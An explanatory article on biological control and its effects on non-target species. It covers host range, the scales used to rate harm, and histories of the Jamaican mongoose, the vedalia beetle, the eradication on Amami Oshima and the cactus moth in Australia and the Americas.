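# Biological control introductions and their effects on non-target species

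## What biological control is, and what counts as a non-target effect

Biological control is the use of one living thing to suppress another that people regard as a pest. The pest may be an insect, a weed, a rabbit or a plant disease, and the organism used against it may be a wasp, a beetle, a fungus or a virus. The best-known form targets a plant or insect that has reached a new country without the insects and diseases that attacked it at home, and has multiplied until it became a pest. People find one of its natural enemies in the place it came from and release that enemy in the new country.

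Ecologists call the first half of this reasoning the enemy release hypothesis, and *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (2026) describes it as the theoretical foundation of biological control. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, report that more evidence counts against the hypothesis than for it, and that the release may last as little as fifty years because an invading plant gradually picks up new enemies. Many successful invaders carry heavy loads of insects and outgrow the damage. A well-chosen enemy may still suppress a weed whose success had other causes, but the hypothesis alone gives no assurance that it will.

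Stenberg, Sundh and colleagues (2021), in *When is it biological control?*, tried to clarify the terminology. Their definition requires three separate parties: a pest, a human who benefits from its control, and a living control agent that attacks the pest. They count viruses as control agents. They exclude plant extracts such as pyrethrum, which are not alive, and crops that carry a bacterial gene for an insect toxin, because they hold that an organism cannot be its own control agent. Usage still varies. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), the treaty under which governments agree on plant-health rules, has a standard on control agents called ISPM 3. In the draft plan *Revision of ISPM 3* (2026), the IPPC calls that standard out of date and assigns an expert group to write clear, consistent definitions of terms, including "biological control agent".

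### A classical programme, step by step

Classical biological control means releasing a foreign control agent once or a few times so that it settles permanently. Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of the procedure in *The Application of Classical Biological Control for the Management of Established Invasive Alien Species*, prepared for the Convention on Biological Diversity.

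A programme begins with agreement that the target, the pest or weed that the control agent is meant to reduce, is unwanted, since a plant that some people consider a weed may be grown by others in their gardens. Sheppard and colleagues want broad consent early, because programmes generally run for more than ten years and because the releases are "likely to be uncontrollable", with effects across a landscape or a continent. Australia has a government committee for nominating targets, and a Biological Control Act under which officials can decide when people disagree. A programme also needs a definition of success. On a farm, this may be a pest density too low to matter economically. In a nature reserve, the goal is harder to set because another weed may replace the target, and the return of native plants is a better measure than the decline of the target.

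Researchers then identify the target precisely and work out where it evolved. They survey that region, or the parts of it with a climate like the invaded country's, ideally over several seasons and years, and collect what they find feeding on the target. A species that leaves the target's close relatives untouched where they grow alongside it shows an early hint of a narrow diet. Researchers also need to identify what they collect correctly, because insects that look alike may eat different things, and such mix-ups have led people to release species that nobody had assessed.

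Researchers quarantine a shortlist of candidate agents and expose each one to other species to see which it attacks. The risk assessment covers harm to other species, including threatened ones, harm to people, and effects on soil, water and air. A regulator then decides whether to approve the release, usually after public comment and scientific review. Some regulators weigh only the risks, while others also consider the benefits and the consequences of leaving the target alone. Countries with land borders commonly consult their neighbours.

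Quarantine also rids the colony of parasites and diseases, so the control agent can escape its enemies much as the pest did. Sheppard and colleagues list this among the reasons why an insect that is scarce at home can become abundant and effective abroad. Breeding enough agents for release is costly, and many generations in captivity can reduce a colony's genetic diversity. If people release too few, males and females may fail to find each other. Repeated releases are common. Once the agent is breeding well somewhere, organisers may hold open days where landowners collect some to take home.

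Monitoring is the last step in a biological control programme. In New Zealand, weed researchers first check whether the control agent has established, meaning that it has formed a lasting, breeding population. If it has, they assess how numerous it is, then whether the weed is declining, and finally the economic or ecological value of that decline. A full monitoring plan also includes checks for attacks on other species. Biological control rarely eradicates its target, and eradication is not usually the aim.

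### Why the benefit and the risk have the same source

In augmentative biological control, growers release large numbers of a control agent for a temporary effect and repeat the release when the pest returns. Growers in many countries release *Trichogramma* wasps against moth pests of maize, an example given in *Selective Breeding and Trait Improvement of Insect Natural Enemies* (2026). In a greenhouse, the agent may run out of food after the harvest. Companies can build a business on repeat sales, but classical control gives them little to sell, so public or non-profit bodies generally pay for it. The distinction between augmentative and classical control depends on intention, and a foreign species intended for one season may still establish a lasting population.

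Classical control is commercially weak because the agent breeds in the field, but this is also its practical strength. The agent can follow the target over hills and into places spraying crews would not reach. Most of the spending comes before release, on research and testing, and the benefits build up for years afterwards at little further cost beyond monitoring and some redistribution.

The same ability to breed and travel makes a mistake hard to correct. A farmer can stop buying a pesticide that has unwanted effects, but an established insect keeps reproducing, and van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, note that eradicating it may be difficult or impossible. It also does not stop at the border of the country that approved it. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*,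 trace both the benefits and the risks to the organisms' ability to perpetuate and disperse themselves. A control agent that could do neither would be safer, but it would have to be bought and released repeatedly.

### Specialists, generalists and host range

A self-spreading control agent is limited mostly by its diet. A specialist feeds on one or a few kinds of host or prey. The insect *Tectococcus ovatus*, for example, attacks strawberry guava but not common guava. A generalist feeds on many kinds. The harlequin ladybird, for example, eats aphids, scale insects, other ladybirds, caterpillars, mites and fruit. When a specialist succeeds, its food runs short and its numbers fall, whereas a generalist can switch to other food and stay abundant.

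Some practitioners want generalist natural enemies. Van Lenteren and Bueno set out their reasons: a generalist may attack several pests in one crop, and it can survive on other prey while the pest is scarce, so it is still there when the pest returns. The argument for specialists is that they may be better adapted to finding their host and reducing it to low numbers, and they pose less risk to other species. This argument is stronger for permanent releases, because the alternative prey that keeps a generalist alive may be a native species.

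Many specialists are parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. For instance, a parasitoid wasp lays an egg in a caterpillar, and the larva eats the caterpillar from within, then lives independently as an adult. Parasitoids often attack fewer species than predators do, though some attack a very wide range.

A control agent's fundamental host range is every species on which it can feed and develop in tests, and its realised host range is the set it uses in the field. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) describes three leaf beetles that South African researchers considered for use against invasive nightshades. All three developed on eggplant in the laboratory, but nobody had recorded any of them as an eggplant pest in its native range. Eggplant was therefore in the fundamental range and seemed to be outside the realised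 one. After the releases, observers recorded a single attack, on one private eggplant patch. Neither range alone was enough to decide on a release here, because the laboratory result exaggerated the danger and the field records did not quite rule it out.

### Direct and indirect effects

A non-target effect is any effect of a control agent on a species other than its target. It is direct when the agent attacks that species, as when a parasitoid fly introduced to control a pest moth also parasitizes a native moth. It is indirect when the effect passes through another species. In the south-western United States, the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests in saltcedar, an invasive shrub that has replaced native willows. A beetle introduced to control saltcedar strips the shrub's leaves, which may deprive the bird of nesting sites. Indirect effects can also be beneficial. When viruses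 reduced Australia's rabbits, the foxes and cats that ate them declined too.

A less obvious indirect route is apparent competition, in which two species that do not compete for anything harm each other by feeding the same enemy. Dickie and colleagues illustrate it with a Lotka–Volterra model, a set of equations that track how populations of consumers and the species they eat change together. In their simulation, a slow-growing native plant coexists with its enemies for a long time until a fast-growing invader arrives. The invader takes no space or food from the native plant, but it supports many more of the enemies, which sharply reduce the native population. The invader survives the same attack because it regrows faster. The model is deliberately simple, and Dickie and colleagues expect the effect mainly where invaders are abundant and fast-growing.

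A biological control release that fails to control its target may still harm other species. An agent that feeds on a weed without reducing it keeps its food supply, so its numbers stay high. Sheppard and colleagues cite work suggesting that ineffective but abundant agents are the most likely source of indirect effects.

### Three kinds of direct attack on plants

Hinz and colleagues reviewed direct attacks on non-target plants by agents released to control weeds. They counted attacks on native plants and on useful ones, such as crops, ornamentals and timber trees, but only if the attacks happened under natural conditions in the field. They left out cases where an agent attacked only other invasive plants in the target weed's genus or tribe. They sorted the attacks by how long each could last.

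- **Collateral damage** follows an outbreak. The control agent has eaten most of the target and starts chewing whatever stands nearby, typically within 50 metres or within its own travelling distance. The victims are unrelated plants on which it cannot develop, so the feeding stops after days or a couple of weeks. Hungry *Galerucella* beetles on garden roses in Oregon are an example.
- **Spillover** affects plants in the same family as the target. The control agent may complete some or all of its development on them but cannot maintain a population there, and the attack ends if the target disappears. In Canada the weevil *Mogulones crucifer*, a control agent for the weed houndstongue, also attacked a native relative, but the attack did not persist at sites without houndstongue.
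- **Sustained attack** continues with or without the target, because the control agent can live on the other plant indefinitely. Hinz and colleagues took the colonisation of isolated stands, far from the weed, as one sign of it.

A single release can cause collateral damage, spillover and sustained attack on different plants, as the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* did in Australia. Assigning an effect to one of these categories sometimes takes judgement. Where field information was thin, Hinz and colleagues sometimes inferred sustained attack from what the control agent ate in tests. Dickie and colleagues use "spillover" more loosely, for any case in which enemies that build up on an invader then affect native plants.

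### How severe the harm is

The duration of an attack is not a measure of the damage it does. Suckling and Sforza rated the damage from past releases against weeds on a five-step scale, adapted from the one New Zealand's regulator uses to judge new organisms.

| Step | Individual plants | Population | Example from Suckling and Sforza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding; the control agent seldom develops | No effect | A moth for gorse control, developing poorly on French broom |
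| Minor | Feeding damage | Seasonal feeding on fewer than half the plants, which recover | A beetle for St John's wort, on a Californian relative that remains common |
| Moderate | Lower fitness | The control agent sustains itself on the plant, and reproduction suffers across the population | A rosette weevil for musk thistle, on the native tall thistle |
| Major | Deaths and reduced reproduction | A readily detectable effect | A seed weevil for musk thistle, on the native Platte thistle |
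| Massive | Death before reproduction | Rapid decline and loss of species | The cactus moth, on a rare Florida cactus |

From the moderate step upwards, the scale also covers damage to habitats and other organisms, and the top step includes disruption of whole ecosystems. Suckling and Sforza count only moderate harm and above as "significant" because these steps involve declining plant populations. Their wording for the moderate step is slightly weaker, though, since it refers to impaired reproduction, which may not lead to decline. Rating a case also takes judgement. They rated the damage to tall thistle as moderate but acknowledged that this might be too high.

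### Damaged plants and declining populations

Chewed leaves are evidence that a control agent eats a plant, but showing that the plant is becoming rarer takes separate evidence. Many populations can withstand losses without declining, because most seeds never become adults anyway and a plant that loses its leaves in June may flower the next year.

Ecologists often test for decline with a matrix population model. They sort the plants into life stages, such as seed, rosette and flowering plant, and estimate how likely a plant in each stage is to survive, to move to another stage and to produce offspring in a year. These figures form a matrix *A*. If *n(t)* lists the number of plants in each stage this year, next year's list is

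*n(t + 1) = A n(t)*.

Repeating the calculation year after year normally leads to a population that grows or shrinks by a constant factor, λ. The population grows if λ is above 1, stays the same size if λ is 1, and shrinks if λ is below 1. Suppose insects reduce one plant's λ from 1.3 to 1.1 and another's from 1.02 to 0.97. The first plant's λ falls more, but its population still grows, while the second plant loses about a quarter of its population in ten years.

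In population models of the houndstongue weevil, attack pushed houndstongue below replacement but left its native relative above it. The native plants were damaged, but their population was not on course to disappear. Conversely, an insect that eats only seeds can cause a population to decline while every adult plant looks healthy, because too few seedlings come up to replace the adults.

A botanist can record feeding marks in an afternoon, but estimating a plant population's growth rate, λ, takes years of following marked plants. Hinz and colleagues knew of no spillover that had reduced a plant population, but they note that few studies had looked. Suckling and Sforza reply, in effect, that somebody would probably have noticed serious suppression of a plant. That is plausible for a conspicuous thistle or cactus on well-visited land, but much less so for a small native moth or snail. If nobody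 counted a species before the release, a later count alone cannot reveal a decline.

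## 1872 to 1920: the mongoose and the vedalia beetle

In 1872 a Jamaican sugar planter released nine mongooses to kill the rats in his cane. In 1889 American government entomologists released an Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, to kill an insect that was ruining California's orange groves. Both species established themselves from a few animals and reduced their targets. The beetle then kept to its target, but the mongoose spread across the island and ate native birds and lizards.

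### Nine mongooses in Jamaica

Rats were eating a large part of Jamaica's sugar. Lewis (1953), in *Rats and the Mongoose in Jamaica*, puts the loss on a large estate in 1870 at about a fifth of its produce, and one estate paid rat-catchers a penny per rat for as many as 20,000 rats a year. Before the mongoose, planters had tried other animals. Ferrets died from burrowing fleas. A Cuban ant killed young rats in the districts where it thrived, but it also killed chickens and puppies. Cane toads, which a Mr Davis brought from Barbados in 1844, did not reduce the number of rats and attacked poultry.

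The planter who tried mongooses was William Bancroft Espeut, whose wife had kept one as a pet in Ceylon and watched it kill rats. In *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica*, Espeut (1882) wrote that he also asked a ship's captain, whose mongoose had cleared his ship of rats, and friends who had lived in India. Holmes (2023), in *A plague of weasels and ticks*, a history of the episode, attributes the decision to the pet alone, which is a little unfair. But all of Espeut's witnesses told him that mongooses killed rats, and he recorded nothing about what else the animals might eat.

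Espeut's four male and five female mongooses, one of them pregnant, arrived from India on 13 February 1872 and cost him £9. He released them in four groups, and within six months he noticed less damage to the cane. Within two years he had almost stopped spending money on killing rats. Neighbours who had laughed at him began buying mongooses from people who trapped them on his land, at first for £1 each and later for as little as five shillings. Other estates had imported mongooses bred in captivity in London, but Lewis repeats one owner's complaint that those animals were afraid of rats. All of Jamaica's mongooses probably descend from the nine Espeut imported.

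Ten years after the release, Espeut put the benefit at more than £150,000 a year. Daniel Morris, the government botanist, put it at £100,000 or more, and Lewis gives an estimate of £45,000. Rats had supposedly cost the island at least £100,000 a year before the release, so if the larger figures are right, the mongooses had nearly ended the losses. None of the three estimates was based on a count of rats. Espeut also credited the mongoose with a tenfold rise in cocoa exports between 1875 and 1880. In the same paper he admitted that quail and other ground-nesting birds had declined.

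Morris warned in 1882 that such a prolific predator was bound to affect every animal it could catch. In 1890 the governor appointed a commission, and some of its members concluded that the mongoose had harmed the island more than it had benefited the planters. Wildlife had suffered most, followed by smallholders and peasants. The commission also proposed a law against releasing any animal that might become a similar pest. Its evidence came largely from planters' statements, because nobody had surveyed the wildlife. Holmes recounts that at about this time Espeut gave a visiting ornithologist a later date for his release of the mongooses and became less eager to take credit for the island's whole mongoose population.

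By then Espeut and others had sent mongooses to Cuba, Puerto Rico, Grenada, Barbados and elsewhere. Barbados protected the mongoose by law in 1881 but was paying people to kill it in the early 1900s. An 1883 Hawaiian newspaper item, included in nupepa's *What may have seemed a good idea at the time*, reported that the planter W. H. Purvis was bringing seven mongooses to his estate. Purvis had watched the animal in its native home and promised that it would not bother poultry. As of 2007, nobody had published a study of what the species eats in its native range.

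### Did the mongooses control the rats?

Most published accounts describe the mongoose as an excellent killer of rats in sugar cane fields, according to Hays and Conant's worldwide review of its effects, *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species* (2007). These accounts dispute the common story that the mongoose failed because it hunts by day and rats come out at night, so the two rarely meet. The story is right about the animals' daily habits, and Japan's environment ministry repeats it in *Conservation of the nature on Amami-Oshima Island* (2025), a booklet about an island where people released mongooses in 1979. On Trinidad, rats had been a major pest before the mongoose came, and by 1931 they were rare in the cane. In Fiji, a researcher examined 4,404 mongoose droppings, and rats were the most common food in those from cane fields. Hawaiian planters eventually stopped needing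 the mongoose because rat poisoning had improved.

The best evidence that mongooses failed to control rats comes from St Croix, in the Virgin Islands. One survey there found as many as 50 roof rats per hectare in places, and some cane fields were still losing a quarter of their crop to rats.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between rat species. The roof rat, or black rat, nests in trees, and the brown rat nests on the ground. A census on St Croix and Jamaica found more roof rats and fewer brown rats where mongooses lived. In Puerto Rico brown rats were common only in towns without mongooses. Espeut's main pest was a grey "cane-piece rat" that nested in stone walls, banks and tree roots, but not in trees, so it may have been a kind that mongooses can clear. His identification is uncertain, though. Holmes points out that even naturalists could not agree on which rats Jamaica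 had, and the native cane rat may already have been dying out.

Lewis describes black rats taking refuge in coconut trees after the mongooses came. Black rats also nest in trees on islands without mongooses, so planters were probably seeing, at least in part, one species replacing another. This fits a later observation from Amami Oshima in Japan, where black rats did not increase greatly as trappers removed the mongooses (Ministry of the Environment slides, *奄美大島でマングースを根絶したことの意義*, 2024). The mongooses there had probably never reduced black rats by much, even if mongooses reduced other rats in Jamaican cane.

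### What else the mongooses ate

Rats make up a modest part of a mongoose's diet almost everywhere that anyone has looked. Hays and Conant compiled studies of droppings and stomach contents, with the results as percentages by mass:

| Place | Samples | Mammals | Birds | Reptiles and amphibians | Insects and other invertebrates | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Croix | 36 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 59 | 11 |
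| Puerto Rico | 56 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 70 | 11 |
| Fiji | 4,404 | 10 | 4 | 19 | 44 | 23 |
| Korčula, Croatia | 126 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 45 |
| Hawaii | 86 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 45 | 18 |

Because the mongoose can live on cockroaches and fruit, it can keep eating a rare bird until none are left. Mongooses could be killing a large share of a bird's population even if the bird makes up only 4% of their diet and seems unimportant to their survival.

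It is hard to tell which losses the mongooses caused, because rats, cats, dogs and pigs reached many of the same islands and people were clearing the forests. Comparisons between islands help. Four kinds of rail and swamphen have vanished from every Fijian island with mongooses and survive on islands without them. Researchers who walked transects on 18 Pacific islands found nearly 100 times as many day-active lizards on the 11 islands without mongooses as on the seven with them. An edible frog disappeared from the three islands in its Caribbean range that received mongooses and persists on two that did not. But people chose which islands received mongooses, often for their sugar, so those islands may have differed in other ways.

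In an experiment, five pairs of mongooses placed on a 5.5-hectare Caribbean islet wiped out a ground lizard within a year. Cactus moths then became more common, apparently because the lizard was gone, and the islet's prickly pear population crashed as an indirect effect of the mongooses.

But some of the best-known accusations are wrong. People have blamed the mongoose for the loss of a snake on St Croix and another on Nevis, but the last official sightings of both came more than twenty years before any mongoose arrived. Nobody has seen the Jamaican poorwill, a nocturnal bird, since 1859, thirteen years before Espeut's release. Hays and Conant judged that mongooses probably caused only two bird extinctions: a Fijian rail that vanished within a few years of the 1883 introduction, and the Jamaica petrel, last seen in 1893. A long study on Trinidad found no bird species lost in 61 years. One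 herpetologist examined seven islands of the Lesser Antilles and found no conclusive evidence that mongooses had caused their reptiles to decline. Hays and Conant are less sceptical and accept, for instance, that mongooses eliminated the Antiguan racer, a snake, from Antigua itself, though it survived on small islands nearby.

The Jamaican rock iguana nearly went extinct. Mongooses eat its young, and naturalists had long thought it extinct until someone found a small population in 1990. Conservationists now collect hatchlings, raise them at a zoo in Kingston until they are large enough to defend themselves, and release them into the wild. A release of 33 animals on 14 November 2026 brought the total released to more than 1,000, according to Mongabay's *Jamaica celebrates milestone in effort to bring its native iguana back* (2026).

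The claim that the mongoose also caused a plague of ticks is weak. Visitors to Jamaica in the 1890s found ticks everywhere, and naturalists reasoned that mongooses had eaten the birds and lizards that used to eat the ticks. Officials then claimed that the ticks were killing the mongooses and restoring the balance of nature. Robert Newstead, an entomologist who collected ticks on the island in 1908 and 1909, found mongooses remarkably free of them. Holmes thinks the growth of cattle farming is a more likely source of the ticks. He also argues that the balance-of-nature story suited colonial officials, some of whom had introduced mongooses to other islands.

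According to van Lenteren and Bueno, the mongoose reduced rats but also damaged crops and became a reservoir for rabies, which it can pass to people and livestock. Planters in Barbados complained in 1904 that, with birds, lizards and toads now scarce, insects had multiplied and were causing heavy losses of sugar. Rabies has forced governments to run large control campaigns. In Grenada in the mid-1970s, staff spread poisoned bait for about nine months and cut the density of mongooses by two-thirds, but the population recovered within six months.

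### The vedalia beetle in California

In California, the pest was the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that spends most of its life attached to a plant. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* traces the outbreak to 1868, when workers at a Menlo Park nursery noticed hairy white bugs on their acacias. Over the next twenty years the scale devastated the young citrus industry. Growers tried many remedies, including fumigating trees with hydrogen cyanide.

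The scale came from Australia, and in 1888 Albert Koebele of the US Department of Agriculture went there to find out what ate it. He found a small ladybird, *Rodolia cardinalis*, and shipped live beetles home. Histories usually give the total for the first consignments as 129 beetles. Entomologists released the first of them in an orchard near Los Angeles in April 1889, and by the end of the year the outbreak was over. Heimpel and Cock (2017), in *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control*, call this the first widely acknowledged success of classical biological control and also credit a parasitic fly from the same project.

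The beetle's habits explain most of the speed. It feeds almost entirely on this scale and a few close relatives, and it lays its eggs on or beside them, so the larvae hatch next to their food. In warm weather it can complete a generation in about a month, while the scale completes only two or three a year. If each female left ten daughters that survived to breed, a hundred females would have a million female descendants in the fourth generation, about four months later. Mongooses breed far more slowly. On Amami Oshima their numbers grew by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years.

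Once the scale became scarce, the beetles' numbers fell too, as happens with successful specialists. Heimpel and Cock call such control agents "search-and-destroy" and regard this kind of effectiveness as part of what makes a specialist safe.

Espeut and Koebele both looked for an animal that ate the pest, and no rule required either man to test it on other species. Koebele's method was better in one respect, since searching the pest's homeland for what attacked it is a good way to find specialists. But he still relied on the beetle's diet turning out to be narrow. Researchers tested that diet more than a century later, before releasing the beetle in the Galápagos Islands.

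### The releases that followed

The entomologist Paul DeBach later compared the California project to "a shot heard around the world". The beetle had shown that a government could end an insect plague cheaply with a few imported insects, and other governments wanted to do the same. Holmes describes how colonial pest control shifted over the following decades from mammals to parasitic insects, under the guidance of entomological institutions. This was an improvement because many of those insects had narrower diets than a mongoose, but people chose the species largely for their potential benefits. Heimpel and Cock call the period from 1888 to 1990 the "benefits era". Researchers studied how often introductions succeeded and which traits made a control agent effective, but until the 1980s they seldom considered the risk to native species, particularly when the target was an insect. The fly *Compsilura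 concinnata*, released in these years, also attacks native North American moths.

Van Lenteren and Bueno judge the early practitioners less harshly, arguing that most biological control researchers knew enough ecology to recognize the risks and considered them, although nobody demanded a formal analysis. That may well be true, but it is hard to check. They also note that, until about fifty years ago, people did not usually monitor releases for harmful effects.

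Mosquitofish are two closely related species of small American fish that eat mosquito larvae. From the early twentieth century, health officials stocked them in ponds and ditches around the world to fight mosquitoes and malaria. Mosquitofish breed quickly and eat the eggs and young of other fish and of amphibians. In the American south-west they displaced the Gila topminnow, a native fish of about the same size. Heimpel and Cock list mosquitofish and the mongoose among ten introductions that did well-documented harm to populations of native species.

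### Removing the mongoose

For most of the twentieth century, people who wanted to get rid of mongooses could only keep trapping them. Eradication succeeded on a few very small islands. On Buck Island in the Virgin Islands, a first ten-year campaign of trapping and poisoning failed when the ranger in charge moved to another post, but a later campaign with box traps succeeded. Before 2024, the largest island cleared by a planned campaign was Fajou, off Guadeloupe, which covers about one square kilometre. Trappers caught 76 mongooses there.

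Amami Oshima is an island of 712 square kilometres in southern Japan. In 1979, 89 years after Jamaica's commission, people brought around thirty mongooses there to control the habu, a venomous snake. The mongooses came from Okinawa, where the species had been released in 1910 to control rats and the habu. The habu population on Amami did not shrink significantly, but *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information* (Watari et al., 2013) reports that seven native vertebrates had declined near the release point, where mongooses were densest. In one survey area, a group of native species that included the Amami rabbit had fallen by 2002 to about a fifth of its earlier level.

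Ishii (2025), in *根絶を達成した奄美大島マングース防除事業について*, describes how the response developed. Local governments began paying for trapped mongooses in 1993 to protect crops and poultry. Surveys between 1996 and 1999 found that mongooses occupied about 40% of the island and numbered between 5,000 and 10,000. Thirty animals increasing by 40% a year would reach about 9,000 in seventeen years, which is consistent with the survey estimate. The national government took up the work in 2000 and still paid per animal. Numbers fell, but the mongooses kept spreading because there was too little trapping in the forests and wherever they were sparse. A bounty encourages people to trap where mongooses are easy to catch, but eradication also requires trapping where they are hard to catch.

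In 2005 the ministry replaced the bounty with a full-time team, the Amami Mongoose Busters. The team eventually laid more than 30,000 traps across almost the whole island and ran over 300 automatic cameras. Kill traps did not need daily visits, so each worker could look after more of them, but the traps also killed native rats until the team redesigned them. From 2008, dogs helped find the remaining mongooses. One small group survived on a roadside slope under rockfall netting, where neither traps nor dogs worked well, so the team used poisoned bait there in 2017 and 2018. The team caught the last known mongoose in April 2018.

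Empty traps do not prove that an island is empty, so the ministry's scientists estimated the probability that no mongooses remained. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose that after the last capture there is an even chance that the island is clear, and that a year's searching would find any survivors 60% of the time. If survivors exist, the chance of missing them for five years running is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. After five blank years, the probability that the island is clear is therefore

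0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.99.

The two models the scientists used were more elaborate and gave 99.7% and 98.9%. Japan's Ministry of the Environment announced the eradication on 3 September 2024 in its *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024).

The campaign caught more than 32,600 mongooses. From 2000 to 2024 it cost 3.573 billion yen (roughly US$25 million at the exchange rate of the time), or about 119 million yen for each of the thirty animals released. The full-time staff alone worked 820 person-years. Native rodents, frogs and the Amami rabbit recovered as the mongooses declined. In 2026 the ministry completed its protection work for two rare birds of the region and credited mongoose control with part of their recovery (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *Protection efforts complete for 2 rare bird species in Japan's Nansei islands*, 2026).

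Okinawa's main island still has mongooses. The Japan Times (2024) reported no prospect of eradicating them, although control in the north was making progress. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *奄美大島におけるマングース侵入・定着防止計画* (2024), a plan for keeping mongooses from returning to Amami, notes that the Okinawa rail, a native bird, is recovering in the north. Amami still uses cameras and dogs because cargo from Okinawa could bring mongooses back.

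## 1926 to now: the cactus moth and the cane toad

The vedalia beetle's success in California had persuaded governments that an imported insect could end an infestation, and by the 1920s Australia had a much larger one, of prickly pear cactus. In 1926 Australian entomologists released a South American moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, and within about ten years it had helped to clear cactus from an area as large as the United Kingdom. In 1935 the Queensland sugar industry released the cane toad to control beetles in its fields. The toads brought no measurable benefit to the cane, and they poisoned native predators across the north of the continent. The moth was the more successful release in Australia, but people also introduced it elsewhere, with worse results.

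### Clearing the prickly pear

Prickly pears are American cacti of the genus *Opuntia*. They grow in flat, fleshy pads that can take root if they fall to the ground. Settlers planted several kinds in Australia as hedges and garden plants, and by the mid-1920s the cactus had overrun about 25 million hectares, mostly in Queensland and New South Wales. Perhaps half of that land was too thickly covered to farm, and poisoning the cactus often cost more than the land was worth.

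The Commonwealth Prickly Pear Board, a government body, sent entomologists to the Americas to collect insects that ate prickly pear. Before releasing any, its staff confined the insects with crops and other useful plants to see whether they would feed or starve. They were more careful than Espeut or Koebele had been. They tested no native cacti because Australia has none.

The female cactus moth lays her eggs end to end in a stick that resembles a cactus spine. According to *Challenges Inherent in Controlling Prickly Pear Species*, the caterpillars hatch together and break through the pad's tough skin as a group. They then tunnel through the pad until only the fibres remain. Diseases that enter through the wounds help kill the plant. Old, woody pads resist attack better than young ones.

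The Australian moths descended from fewer than 3,000 eggs, which the Board's staff shipped from Argentina in 1925 to breed moths in cages. If every egg survived and each female laid a hundred eggs, half of them female, the population would grow fiftyfold each generation, and 3,000 eggs would become more than eighteen billion in four generations. Losses were heavy, but the Board still distributed between two and three billion eggs in about five years from 1926. Landholders fixed the egg sticks to the cactus on their own land.

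Most of the dense cactus had collapsed by 1932. Some grew back while the moths were short of food, but the moths then multiplied on the regrowth and destroyed most of that too. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* credits the moth with eliminating about 25 million hectares of cactus. But the University of Texas at Austin, where researchers now study the moth as an invader, says mass releases of cochineal bugs, which suck the sap of cacti, made the moth more effective. According to the university, the Australian programme removed 90% of the prickly pear across millions of acres in ten years.

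Other countries tried to repeat this result, and some failed. South Africa released the moth in 1933, but it worked less well in parts of southern Africa, possibly because the cactus species suited it less and predators ate more of the caterpillars. It never established in Kenya.

### The same moth among native cacti

In 1957 the moth was introduced to the small Caribbean island of Nevis, where cattle owners wanted fewer cacti. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* records that the targets included native cacti as well as introduced ones. Antigua, Montserrat, St Kitts and the Cayman Islands also used the moth in those years. By the 1980s it had reached Cuba, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico and the Bahamas, probably on its own. In 1989 it appeared in the Florida Keys. It may have crossed on the wind or in a hurricane, but it is equally possible that it came with imported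 cactus plants or in airline luggage. It has since spread north to North Carolina and west to Texas.

The moth's diet was already broad for its genus before it was introduced elsewhere. In its homeland it eats eight species of *Opuntia* and one close relative, while the other species in its genus each eat a single host. That is still a narrow diet for an insect, and narrow enough for release in a country without native cacti. North America, however, has more than 80 native prickly pears. Although the moth evolved far from them, it can eat many of them because their chemical defences resemble those of its original hosts.

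The Australian campaign had shown on an enormous scale that the caterpillars could kill *Opuntia stricta*, the main weed there. The plant is native to the Caribbean and the south-eastern United States, and Florida lists it as threatened. The clearing of paddocks in Queensland was therefore evidence that the caterpillars would kill the same plant in Florida.

The Board's tests had shown that the moth would leave Australia's crops and pasture plants alone. But tests designed for one country may not protect plants in others that the moth reaches. The result would have been different in Mexico, where prickly pear is a crop. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* puts Mexican plantings at 150,000 hectares for fodder, 60,000 for fruit and 10,500 for the edible pads, with more than three million hectares of wild prickly pear.

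Suckling and Sforza gave their top rating, "massive", to only one case in their whole review, the moth's attack on a rare cactus in Florida, *Opuntia spinosissima*. They rated the harm to five other cacti in Florida or on Nevis and St Kitts as major. Tests suggested that several more North American species faced major or massive harm if the moth reached them, while others would probably resist it. Suckling and Sforza described the Florida outcome as predictable. (Whether harm in a place where nobody released the moth belongs in a count of harmful releases is partly a matter of definition.)

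Florida has two common native prickly pears, and the moth attacks both. *O. stricta* can grow into a shrub two metres tall, and *O. humifusa* usually stays below 60 centimetres. Field studies in the south-east have found that these plants have died at a higher rate since the moth arrived, and that the populations have shifted towards smaller plants that reproduce less. These changes cannot all be attributed to the moth, because a native moth with similar habits also bores into the pads, a native bug and a scale insect feed on them, and weather affects growth. *The influence of herbivory and weather on the vital rates* is a study of both species in Florida that was designed to separate these causes. The increase in deaths and the fall in reproduction together suggest that the populations are declining, but proving it would take a population model.

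### Holding the moth back

Mexico has so far kept the moth off its mainland. In July 2006 and May 2007 officials found it on two islands near Cancún, Isla Mujeres and Isla Contoy. They baited traps with the scent that females use to attract males, destroyed host plants, and released mass-reared moths sterilised with radiation, so that most matings by wild females would produce no offspring. Both outbreaks were small, and the programme eradicated them.

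The United States used the same methods against a moving front on a continent, with less success. Federal staff released sterile males and destroyed infested cactus beyond the edge of the invasion, and Mexico helped to pay. Rob Plowes, a University of Texas researcher, told Marfa Public Radio in *An invasive bug could wipe out Texas cactuses* that this was probably the first time Mexico had sent money to the US government to slow an insect heading its way. The campaign did not stop the moth but gave researchers time to look for another method. Insecticide is a poor option because it could poison rare insects that live on or near the cactus. Texas Invasives' *Cactoblastis cactorum Berg 1885 (Cactus moth)* lists the endangered Schaus swallowtail butterfly among them.

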